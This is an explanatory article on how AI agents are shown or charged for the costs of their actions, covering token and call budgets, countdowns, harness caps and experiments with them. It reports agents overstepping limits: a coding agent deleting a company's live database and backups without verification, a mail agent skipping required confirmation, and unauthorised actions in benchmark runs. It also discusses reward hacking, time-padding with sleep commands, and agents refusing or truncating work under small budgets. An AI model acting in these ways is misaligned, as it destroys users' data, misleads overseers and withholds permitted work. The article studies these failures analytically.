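# Telling AI agents what their actions cost: methods, effects on behaviour and ways it goes wrong

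## How a cost can reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads what they return. The tools may search the web, run a program, send a message or delete a file. Every call takes time, money or computation, and some calls also cause unwanted changes. Developers have begun to put information about these costs where the model can read it while it works, hoping the agent will use fewer resources and do less damage. A method that helps with one of these goals may not help with the other, and may even work against it.

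### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. In one of its worked examples, a user asks an agent with access to her mailbox to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete the promotional mail of the last six months.

The model only reads and writes text, so it cannot act on the mailbox directly. The software around the model, called the harness, does that. It assembles a prompt from the owner's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for searching, opening, archiving and deleting messages. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. That added text is called tool feedback. After a search, it might be a list of 900 messages, and the model's next call might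 open a few of them or delete them all. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this cycle in its guide for developers, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes nearly the same one for OpenAI's coding agent.

Models read and write in tokens, which are small units of text, and providers charge by the token. The harness sends the whole history again on each pass, so the prompt keeps growing. If every pass adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth pass sends 10,000 and the ten together send 55,000. Bolin notes that the total grows with the square of the conversation's length, although providers can reuse the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the cost of running the model grows roughly linearly. A useless call therefore costs more than it first appears to, because its result stays in the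 prompt and the model processes it again on every later turn. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on training agents to make fewer calls, starts from this problem. On one question in that paper, three agents of the same size all found the right answer, with 15, 3 and 7 calls.

### Spending and damage

The time, money, tokens and calls that an action uses are its resource cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, put most of this into one figure:

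$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

Here $c_{\text{token}}$ is the provider's charge for the tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls the agent made to tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of one call to that tool. Tool calls also increase the token charge, because the model must read whatever the tools return.

That sum does not measure what a call did to the world. A side effect is a change that the task did not require, such as the loss of a boarding pass that an airline had sent with its special offers. OpenAI uses the term more widely and counts money spent, and even tokens generated, among an agent's side effects. This makes some sense, since the user bears all of these, but it hides a conflict between avoiding unwanted changes and spending less. An agent can delete the promotions folder with one inexpensive call, but it needs several to check the folder first by listing the contents,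 opening the doubtful messages and asking the owner about the rest. In OpenAI's example, the well-behaved agent costs more to run because it offers to show the user the list of newsletters before it unsubscribes, and to archive the promotions so that she can get them back.

An agent's action can score well on the number of calls and the time it takes, yet still do great damage. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to a cloud provider. The model's later output stated that it had guessed and had skipped verification.

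An agent can finish its task and still do something it wasn't authorised to do, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found that agents did both in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. This matters because ordinary requests often leave out details, such as whether a shop's receipt counts as promotional mail, and OpenAI, for one, expects agents to fill in such details while controlling their effects on the real world. The rates also differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed the tasks about equally often, so a developer who looks only at completed tasks will not see which model takes more unauthorised actions.

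### Shown, stated, enforced or charged

A cost can enter an agent's work in four ways, and a developer can combine them.

The simplest method is to show the agent the cost. The harness can add a line to the tool feedback with the number of calls used and the number left, as Liu and colleagues do after every tool response. Side effects can be shown with an effect label, a note on a tool that states whether it only reads, changes something, or does something irreversible. Agents don't always see their costs by default. Anthropic's kit, for example, sends the cost of a run to the developer's program after the loop has ended, when the agent has no decisions left to make.

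A developer or user can also state a cost as a rule or a budget, such as "ask before deleting anything" or "use no more than 30 calls". OpenAI suggests writing such terms into a structured record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Stating a budget does not enforce it. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, for example, give the model an advisory countdown of tokens, which it may overrun. A separate setting cuts off each response at a fixed length.

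Text can also disappear from the prompt, because a model can take in only so many tokens at once and the harness replaces older text with a summary when the prompt nears that limit. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting on her mail. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real one the agent went ahead without asking, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The database entry also includes Yue's explanation that the instruction was lost when the harness summarised the conversation. Anthropic warns developers that instructions can be lost this way, and advises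 them to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts with every request.

The harness enforces a hard cap, so the cap works whether or not the model remembers or obeys it. Anthropic's harness can stop a run after a set number of turns or dollars, but it checks spending only after each response arrives, so the last response can push the total slightly over the limit. Docker's *Budget* setting accepts ceilings in money, tokens or working time. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out, in discussing caps during training, that a low limit on calls can cut off an attempt that was on its way to the right answer. A spending ceiling also gives little protection against damage, because one call in nine seconds would pass under any limit that let the agent do useful work. To limit damage, the harness has to block particular actions, such as every call to the delete tool. The agent then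 gets a rejection message in its tool feedback and usually tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

The remaining route is to charge the cost during training, which takes a little more explaining. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and score. The model's policy is its rule for acting: given the prompt so far, it fixes how probable each next action is, whether that action is a tool call or a final reply. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, nothing but success shapes the policy. If the developer subtracts a charged cost, so that

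$$\text{reward} = \text{success} - \lambda \times \text{cost},$$

then cheap successes score higher than dear ones, and the number $\lambda$ settles by how much. An impact penalty is a charged cost that grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings, though Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, observes that the existing measures of impact apply mainly to simple environments such as simulated grids. Once training is over nobody has to charge the agent any more. If the training worked, the policy has changed and the habit stays.

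### Information and incentive

Showing a cost gives an agent information. It does not by itself give the agent a reason to act on it.

Suppose one way of doing a task succeeds 90% of the time and costs \$5, and another succeeds 89% of the time and costs \$0.10. An agent scored only on success should choose the \$5 option, because price doesn't affect its score. Printing the prices after every tool call doesn't change this. Much ordinary training works the same way. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so needless calls carry no penalty as long as the answer is right.

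Whoever pays the bill would see it differently. The more expensive route costs an extra \$4.90 a run and succeeds one more time in a hundred, which comes to \$490 for each additional success. That is far too much for a tidy mailbox but might be a bargain for a tax filing. So even an agent willing to save money needs to know roughly what a success is worth in dollars, as well as the two prices. The parameter $\lambda$ supplies that value, and the cheap route scores higher once each dollar spent reduces the agent's reward by more than about 0.002.

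The same reasoning applies to side effects. If the score depends only on whether the promotional mail is gone, an agent that reads "deletion is permanent" on a label still has no reason to archive the mail instead of deleting it.

Three things could give an agent a reason to take the cheaper route. One is a binding limit. Under a cap of \$3, the \$5 route cannot finish, so even an agent that pursues only success should take the cheaper one, provided it can see both the price and the cap. If it can't, it will start on the expensive route and the harness will stop it partway. A cap of \$20 doesn't change the choice. Another is an instruction to economise or to avoid irreversible steps, which makes restraint part of the task for as long as the instruction stays in the prompt and the model follows it. The third is habit, learned in training under a charged cost or perhaps picked up from human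 writing in which people with little money left spend it carefully.

The argument is weakest as a prediction for that last possibility, because it holds for an agent that maximises a single score, and a deployed language model only loosely fits that description. A model that reads "3 calls remaining" may well take this as a hint about what its user wants. Liu and colleagues based their method on a similar hypothesis, that a model would adapt its strategy without further training if it could see its budget. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

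### Careful or merely cheap

Some people expect agents to behave better when they can see costs, and their reasoning is plausible. An agent that can see what it has used and what remains can plan, for example by skipping a search that would repeat the previous one. An agent that knows which steps are permanent can save its checking for those, for example by looking inside a folder before deleting it.

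The rival expectation is that an agent shown its costs will check its work less, because checking adds to those costs and on most days nobody notices when it is skipped. Anthropic says that the lower levels of its effort setting, which controls how much work Claude puts into a task, direct the model to think more briefly and make fewer checks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the user chooses the setting and the model isn't shown a price. Stronger pressure can have worse effects. In *CARE-PO*, a comparison model trained with a conventional reward for efficiency drifted, partway through training, towards making no tool calls at all. The paper's proposed method avoided this collapse, so charging for calls doesn't inevitably cause it. A mailbox agent that stopped making tool calls would cost very little to run, but it would leave the mailbox unchanged.

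The general name for this problem is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by means its designer did not intend. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines it formally. For a task $x$ and a solution $a$, let $R(x,a)$ be the proxy reward, the score used in training, and let $R^*(x,a)$ be the score for what the designer wanted, both between 0 and 1. The solution is a hack when $R \geq \tau_R$ and $R^* \leq \tau_G$, where $\tau_R$ is a high threshold and $\tau_G$ is a low one. For example, if a mailbox measure rewards an empty promotions folder and few calls, deleting the folder unread brings $R$ close to 1, but $R^*$ is low if the folder contained a boarding pass.

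This can happen without any scheming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts under-investment in unmeasured qualities as a form of reward hacking, and care with other people's mail can easily go unmeasured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the opposite distortion, in which agents run a search only to satisfy a measure that requires tool use, then guess the answer from what they already know.

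A cost that appears only in the prompt may still lead to reward hacking, though training probably makes the problem worse. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling with further reinforcement learning, but this compares a single family of models on a single benchmark. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Pan and colleagues that feedback loops can produce reward hacking while a model is in use, with no change to its weights. A running tally of costs in the tool feedback is a kind of feedback loop. The hopeful and the gloomy expectations both predict fewer calls, so someone has to check the mailbox, as well as the bill, to tell which is right.

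## Showing a budget of tool calls or time

In an influential experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents that were shown their budgets got more answers right. They also usually made more calls than agents that weren't shown a budget, and they cost more at every limit where the researchers reported costs for both. The extra spending didn't trouble the researchers, who ran the experiment because they had noticed agents giving up too early, but it might trouble a developer who wants to reduce costs.

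### How the Budget Tracker works

In the main tests, an agent answered questions using a web search tool and a tool that opens pages. The harness limited the number of calls to each tool and ended the run when the agent reached either limit. The Budget Tracker is text that the harness adds to the prompt in two places.

The first is a set of guidelines, given at the start of the run, that divides the budget into four bands. While at least 70% remains, the agent should send three to five varied queries at a time and open two or three promising pages. Between 70% and 30%, it should send two or three precise queries and open one or two pages. Between 30% and 10%, it should send one query and open at most one page, to settle a single fact or finish the answer. Below 10%, it should avoid the tool that is running out, and if it is still unsure and has no calls left, it should answer "None".

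The second is a count of the calls used and left for each tool, shown after every tool result. For example, an agent with ten calls per tool might read that it has used 4 queries and 1 page, and has 6 queries and 9 pages left. These numbers are in the prompt when the agent writes its next step, and the guidelines require it to justify each choice of tool by the calls that remain.

Liu and colleagues compared runs using the cost formula from the previous section. They priced tokens at the provider's rates and each search or page at 0.1 cents.

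### The same limit with and without the count

Their best-known figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. With the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question. Without the tracker and with a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 12.6% correctly at 9.9 cents per question, so the tracked agent did as well for 31% less money.

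This comparison changes two things at once, because the tracked agent also had a tenth of the allowance. An untracked agent with the same limit of 10 calls per tool cost 5.2 cents a question and scored 10.3%. At an equal limit, the tracker therefore raised spending by almost a third. Costs also rose, though less sharply, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software repositories.

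| Task | Limit on calls | Untracked: score and cost | Tracked: score and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10 per tool | 10.3%, 5.2¢ | 12.8%, 6.8¢ |
| τ²-bench | 10 | 47.8%, 2.64¢ | 55.5%, 2.72¢ |
| τ²-bench | 30 | 59.0%, 2.89¢ | 61.4%, 3.00¢ |
| τ²-bench | 50 | 59.0%, 2.89¢ | 63.2%, 3.04¢ |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 36.8%, 18.50¢ | 55.4%, 18.88¢ |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 63.0%, 21.59¢ | 70.0%, 23.31¢ |

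Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a correct answer is worth to the user. On BrowseComp with 10 calls per tool, the untracked agent spent about 50 cents per correct answer and the tracked agent about 53 cents. The extra correct answers cost roughly 64 cents each. Many users would accept that price for the added accuracy, but tracking did not save money.

The tracked agent made 1.1 more calls per question, which added only 0.11 cents at the flat price. The other 1.5 cents of the increase went on tokens, probably because the agent opened nearly twice as many pages (1.09 against 0.60) and had to process the tracker's text on every turn. An agent that sees only a count of calls therefore has poor information about its total cost.

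These experiments are evidence only about agents' use of resources. Searching and opening pages change nothing in the world, and for the shop and software repository tasks, Liu and colleagues reported success, calls and cost, but not unwanted changes.

### Why an agent may treat a budget as permission

The untracked agent barely searched more when it was given a larger allowance. On BrowseComp it averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, because it stopped once it had a plausible answer or judged itself stuck. Showing such an agent how many calls it has left gives it a reason to continue. Similarly, an employee given a hotel budget of \$200 a night may well book a \$200 room, though she would have taken one for \$120 if nobody had mentioned a figure. Her employer may have meant the figure as a ceiling, but she also learns from it what the employer considers reasonable.

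The tracker's wording also encourages more searching. Every count comes with the line "Make the best use of the available resources", and the guidelines recommend broad exploration while at least 70% of the budget remains. With a limit of 100, that advice applies until the agent has sent 30 queries, twice as many as the untracked agent sent in total.

There is some evidence of the same habit with other tasks. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests how agents spend money, and includes 72 tasks that an agent can solve with cheap evidence. All three models spent more on these tasks as the budget grew, although the tasks were no harder. With the largest budget, Gemini's rate of unnecessary deep research, a more expensive option, reached 19.4%.

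Extra calls aren't always wasted, and sometimes there are hardly any. In the coding test with a limit of 50, the untracked agent averaged 46.0 calls, so many of its runs must have reached the limit, presumably with the work unfinished. The tracked agent averaged 45.7 calls and solved 18.6 percentage points more of the problems, most likely because it could see that it was near the limit and submitted its work in time. With a limit of 70, the gain shrank to 7 points. A visible count seems to help most when the harness would otherwise cut the agent off partway, while under a generous limit it is more likely to encourage the agent to continue.

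### Planning by the remaining budget

Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), in which the remaining budget affects how the agent plans and checks its answers. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, which help it find candidate answers, and narrow ones, which help it check those answers. It keeps its plan as a branching checklist, records how much of the budget each step used, and adds or drops branches depending on how much is left.

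When the agent proposes an answer, the harness has the model check it against each clue and choose what to do next. The model can accept the answer, continue the same line of inquiry if it looks promising and enough budget remains, or abandon that line for another. If the model continues or changes course, a summary replaces the old history to keep the prompt short. The process repeats until one of the budgets runs out, and a final model call picks the best accepted answer.

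With 100 calls per tool, BATS got 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions right, about twice the score of the plain agent. It used about 101 calls a question and cost about \$1.10, eleven times as much as the plain agent. Each correct answer cost roughly \$4.50, compared with 79 cents for the plain agent under the same limit. One reason for the higher cost is that BATS starts a fresh attempt after accepting an answer if any budget remains. When Liu and colleagues made it stop at the first accepted answer, it scored 18.7%. Removing the checking step from that version lowered the score to 15.4%, and removing the planning step instead lowered it to 17.0%.

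BATS still relies on the model to work out how a shrinking budget should change its behaviour. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, criticise this reliance and give the job to the harness. Their agent keeps several unfinished lines of research open at once, like branches of a tree. After each step the model scores how much that step added, because models tend to overrate their work when they score it as a whole. The harness then chooses which branch to extend, and the probability of choosing a branch is proportional to

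$$V^{1/r},$$

where $V$ is the branch's accumulated score and $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. If the agent has budgets for both calls and tokens, $r$ is the smaller of the two fractions.

Suppose two branches have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, $r$ is 1 and the harness picks the better branch two times in three. With a quarter left, it raises both scores to the fourth power and picks the better branch 16 times in 17. The search therefore moves from exploring to finishing regardless of how the model interprets the number in its prompt. On four sets of questions that require several linked searches, the method with a tight budget outperformed independent parallel attempts with four times the resources. The method depends on the model's scores, so a branch that the model scores too highly will take up most of the remaining budget.

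### Testing the number apart from the advice

The prompt in Liu and colleagues' appendix contains both the count and the guidelines, and their experiments add or remove the two together. We therefore can't tell whether the agent reacted to "6 remaining", to the instruction to send fewer and more precise queries, or even just to the extra text.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) found something like that last possibility. They gave coding agents short programs with bugs to repair and limited the tokens each run could use. Three groups of agents worked under the same limit. The first group's prompt included a sentence stating the budget. The second group's included a placebo, a sentence of similar length that said the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations and gave no useful information. The third group's had no added sentence.

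The main test used 136 tasks with four runs of each. Agents without a tight limit repaired 73.5% of the programs. Under the limit, agents repaired 53.5% with no added sentence, 57.9% when told their budget, and 60.7% with the placebo. Without the placebo group, Nabi and colleagues would have credited the budget announcement with a gain of 4.4 points. Compared with the placebo, the difference was −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7).

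They also tried a countdown on every turn, an instruction to plan within the budget, and a warning that the attempt would end if the agent exceeded it. None produced a gain close to 10 points, which they had set in advance as the smallest that would matter. In another condition, they told agents the budget was 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it. Those agents used 9,281 tokens on average, six times the stated budget and only 8% less than agents that weren't told about a budget.

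This weakens the case for the tracker but doesn't overturn it. Liu and colleagues had no placebo group, so the added text itself could account for part of their smaller gains, though their 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain that way. The tasks also differ in how much an agent can do with the information. Nabi and colleagues used small open models that submitted one complete program per turn, under a limit that allowed about two attempts, which left little to plan. A web agent choosing between another search and a closer reading of a page can adjust its plan more.

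### Deadlines in seconds

A model can in principle count its calls from the history in its prompt, but it can't count seconds that way. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a model observes tokens but can't directly observe elapsed time, which depends on the hardware, the speed of the tools and how many other users the provider is serving. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) raised the number of simultaneous requests on a single graphics processor from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, although the answers were only slightly longer.

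In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The harness subtracted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this. Some pairs learned the time limit only at the start, while others also saw the seconds remaining on every turn.

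With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, pairs that were told the time limit once reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations, and pairs given a countdown did so in 32%. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the seconds with a limit of between five and nine turns, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time. The timed pairs had exchanged about seven messages on average, which was enough to agree under a turn limit. The agents could therefore bargain and had room to finish, but they did not act as though time was running out. The countdown made them much more likely to accept an offer, but hardly changed the offers they made.

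In another version, the agents saw no number after the opening announcement, only the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" on every turn, and they closed even more deals than the agents with a countdown. This suggests that the agents' main difficulty was turning "137 seconds left" into a decision to settle, a step the reminder made unnecessary. However, an agent can't use the reminder to pace itself, because the wording never changes. Hurrying was also fairly safe in this task, since it meant accepting a reasonable offer early, whereas a mailbox agent given the same instruction might delete a folder without looking inside.

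Sehgal and colleagues later tested whether the countdown helped only by reminding agents of the deadline. Repeating the total time on every turn raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for a countdown in the same batch. Telling the agents to work out the elapsed time themselves had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the countdown's 23.7%. It slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate, from 16.3% to 14.3%, while a countdown raised it to 35.3%. In the original experiment, the countdown had a statistically clear effect in only five of ten model configurations, partly because some models almost never reached a deal under any condition.

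Some newer agents keep time well if they can check a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. Most of this gap remained after the harnesses were swapped, so it comes mainly from the models.

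Agents can fill the time they are given without using it well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's transcripts and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep. The instruction did ask for the full period, so these agents were complying in a sense. A developer who wants the work done by a certain time should state that time as a deadline, since an agent may otherwise try to fill the period.

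### When thinking uses up the time

Even an agent that knows the time may think for too long. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a simulated smartphone with apps for messages, calendars, taxis and so on, in which the clock keeps running while the model writes. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed none of these timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time the model took to write, it completed 34.4%. More reasoning made the model better at ordinary tasks and worse at timed ones:

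| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Ordinary multi-step tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The time tools take also affects which behaviour is best. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines total time as the sum, over all steps, of the model's generation time and the tool's response time. If each tool call takes 50 seconds and the model's own time is negligible, an agent with 500 seconds gets about ten calls however quickly it thinks, so it should prepare each one carefully. If the tool responds at once, shorter thinking leaves time for more attempts. In text adventure games with no tool delay, an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family because it made more moves in the time available. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the larger model did best throughout.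 A budget of ten calls would not show this difference in delay.

Ma and colleagues also gave models a timer to consult while solving science and mathematics problems, then cut the time to three quarters of what each model had previously needed. GPT-5.1 consulted the timer on only 8% of the problems in two of the three sets, and finished on time in 48% and 34% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 consulted it every time but finished on time in only 43% and 75% of cases. An agent may not check a timer, and one that does may still run late. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to finish on time more often by rewarding correct answers that met the deadline. The reward was larger when the model used more of the available time, so it taught the model to meet deadlines but not to save time.

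Late answers can also mislead whoever evaluates such a system. Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, where the harness automatically rejected a sample if the answer came too late. They valued each answer by how much it improved on that automatic rejection. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers from the model's thinking mode arrived in time. The model took longest on the samples where its judgement was worth most, so the late answers had an average value of 0.251, about five times the 0.051 average for those that arrived in time.

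Someone who measured speed and quality separately would multiply the on-time share by the average value of all the answers, and would expect a gain of 0.073 per decision. The system delivered 0.023. When every answer is valid, the size of this error is

$$t(1-t)(\bar v_{\text{late}} - \bar v_{\text{on time}}),$$

where $t$ is the share of answers that arrive on time and each $\bar v$ is an average value. Here it comes to 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The error disappears if late and punctual answers are equally valuable. It came up again in a repeat with 300 new decisions, although the ranking of the fast and thinking modes did not.

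Barazandeh and colleagues found that telling the model its real deadline made little difference. Compared with prompts that allowed 60 seconds, prompts that stated the true deadline changed delivered value by an estimated 0.02 at most, though the intervals extended to 0.048. Requesting a fast answer and a reasoned one together, then using the reasoned one if it arrived in time, did slightly better than the better single mode in a replay of recorded answers. It cost 1.78 times as much as requesting only the reasoned answer, and a later live test was inconclusive.

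### Choosing the unit, the interval and the wording

Calls are probably the easiest unit for an agent to use, because it can see each one in its history. Liu and colleagues preferred them partly because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task needs. Calls suit tools that cost about the same, but they are a weak stand-in for money, since they made up only about a seventh of the tracked agent's bill on BrowseComp. A developer who wants to limit the bill should show tokens, as Anthropic does with its task budgets, or a single sum in cents. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses separate versions of its budget notice for steps, calls and tokens.

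A budget in seconds makes sense when something outside the agent sets a deadline, and the harness then has to show the agent how much time is left. It could also convert that time into turns at the current pace, so that the agent reads "about four turns left". The negotiation results make this worth trying, though Sehgal and colleagues did not test it.

Their results suggest that updating the remaining time on each turn works better than stating a limit once. Updating after every call may not suit every agent, because in a run of 200 calls the old counts pile up in the prompt. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a harness that sends only one update for each tenth of the budget used, then a "FINISH NOW" instruction near the end. In *W&D* (2026), an agent for long research questions gets a countdown and a final message that makes it answer from what it has already found. A closing instruction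 like this adds little to the prompt and protects work that a hard cap might throw away.

The advice given with the number needs the most care, since it can lead the agent to treat a limit as a target. A developer who wants more thorough answers can keep the tracker's line about making the best use of resources. One who wants a lower bill should replace it with a statement that unused calls are welcome, then compare the result with that of a neutral sentence of the same length, as Nabi and colleagues did. It may also help to ask the agent how much more of the budget it expects to need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast this at each step and raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in runs that failed. But the forecasts were often poor, and stronger agents were not reliably better at them, so a harness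 that stopped at every alert would also end some runs that would have succeeded.

A builder also has to decide which actions the budget covers. If looking inside a folder and deleting it both count towards the budget, an agent that is short of calls has a reason to delete without looking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) avoids this problem in a budget for questions to the user by limiting only optional questions. The prompt states that required steps, such as confirming a consequential action, do not count and must still happen. A budget of tool calls could exempt required checks in the same way, with a separate hard cap to stop an agent from checking forever.

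## Token countdowns in deployed agents

Researchers built most of the last section's budget displays for experiments. Developers who use Claude can turn on a ready-made countdown called a task budget, which Anthropic launched in spring 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. The little published evidence on how such countdowns affect deployed agents comes mostly from Anthropic or one of its customers, and much of it describes agents that hurried or stopped too early. In the best-known case, the agent did so with plenty of tokens left.

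### How a task budget counts

When a developer sends Claude a task with a token budget, such as 100,000 tokens, Anthropic's servers insert a count of the remaining tokens into the text the model reads and update it as the model works. The count covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. It applies to one turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one user message, however many requests the harness sends.

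The total is advisory, and Anthropic says Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic suggests combining it with `max_tokens`, which enforces a limit on each response but doesn't cap the whole run. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per request, the minimum Anthropic recommends at its two highest effort settings, an agent that made 40 requests could write 2.56 million tokens without exceeding the limit. A developer who needs a firm ceiling on the run has to set it in the harness, for example with the caps on turns or dollars described earlier.

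Anthropic illustrates the accounting with an agent that checks a code repository for security problems on a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first request, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call, and the count falls to 95,000. The harness runs the tool and sends back the 2,800-token result along with the earlier conversation. The model writes another 4,000 tokens, so the count falls by 6,800 to 88,200. In the third request, the model reads a 1,200-token result and writes a 6,000-token report, which leaves 81,000.

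The harness sent the earlier messages again each time, but the countdown counted each token only once, so the task used 19,000 tokens of its budget. Anthropic does charge for the resent messages, usually at a discount, and it charges more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. At Opus 4.7's launch prices of \$5 per million tokens read and \$25 per million written, 6,000 tokens of reasoning cost 15 cents, and a 6,000-token file costs 3 cents the first time the model reads it. Both lower the countdown by 6,000. An agent trying to preserve its budget therefore has as much reason to skip the file as to think less, even though reading the file is cheaper and may show the agent that it shouldn't delete the file.

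Anthropic, which sells Claude, describes the countdown as a way for the model to pace itself and finish gracefully, but its documentation contains no measurements of tokens saved or tasks completed. The controlled test by Nabi and colleagues found no clear benefit from a countdown on every turn, though it used much smaller models on much shorter tasks.

### When the harness subtracts tokens too

A developer can also send a second number, `remaining`, which sets where the countdown starts. This is necessary when the harness replaces old messages with a summary, because Anthropic's server keeps no record of the removed messages and would otherwise restart the countdown from the full total. For example, if the total is 128,000 tokens and the removed messages used 45,000, the developer would send 83,000.

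The number causes trouble when a harness lowers it after every request but still sends the full history. The server counts all the tokens in that history itself, so it charges the agent twice for its earlier work. In the repository example, Anthropic's rules would produce these countdowns:

| Request | New tokens | Correct countdown | Countdown if the harness also subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
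| 2 | 6,800 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

Before the third request, for example, the harness has counted 11,800 tokens and sends a `remaining` value of 88,200. The server then subtracts those 11,800 tokens again, along with the 7,200 new ones.

The error grows with the length of the run. If the budget is $B$ and each of $n$ requests uses $s$ new tokens, the correct and faulty countdowns are

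$$B - ns \quad\text{and}\quad B - (2n-1)s.$$

After ten requests of 5,000 tokens each, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens should see that it has 50,000 left. The faulty harness shows 5,000 instead, so the agent is likely to wrap up with about half its budget unused. Anthropic warned developers about this early stopping in June 2026.

The mistake may be hard to notice, because Anthropic shows the countdown only to the model and doesn't return it to the harness. The developer gets a thin report with no obvious explanation. Each request also becomes more expensive, because Anthropic can't reuse its computation for any stretch of the prompt that contains a new `remaining` value. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, reused tokens cost only 2.5% of the normal input price for that model, so losing the discount can be expensive. Developers can fix the mistake by setting the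 total once and sending `remaining` only after removing messages, subtracting only the tokens those messages used.

A user can cause a similar problem by typing "Continue" after the agent has used up its budget. Anthropic treats the message as a new turn with a new budget, but as of late 2026 the countdown still includes earlier turns while they stay in the prompt. An agent that has used 100,000 tokens may therefore begin its second turn with almost no tokens left, unless the developer sets a higher total on the next request.

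### Budgets that are too small

An accurate countdown can also make an agent stop early if the token budget is too low. In its June 2026 documentation, Anthropic warned that a clearly insufficient budget can cause "refusal-like behavior". For example, given 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, Claude might decline the job, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advised developers to raise the budget before adjusting anything else if they noticed unexpected refusals.

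The budget in that example is also the smallest the service accepts, so a developer shouldn't treat the minimum as a safe default. The warning is again a vendor's description, and Anthropic gave no failure rates. The models it has released since June may behave differently.

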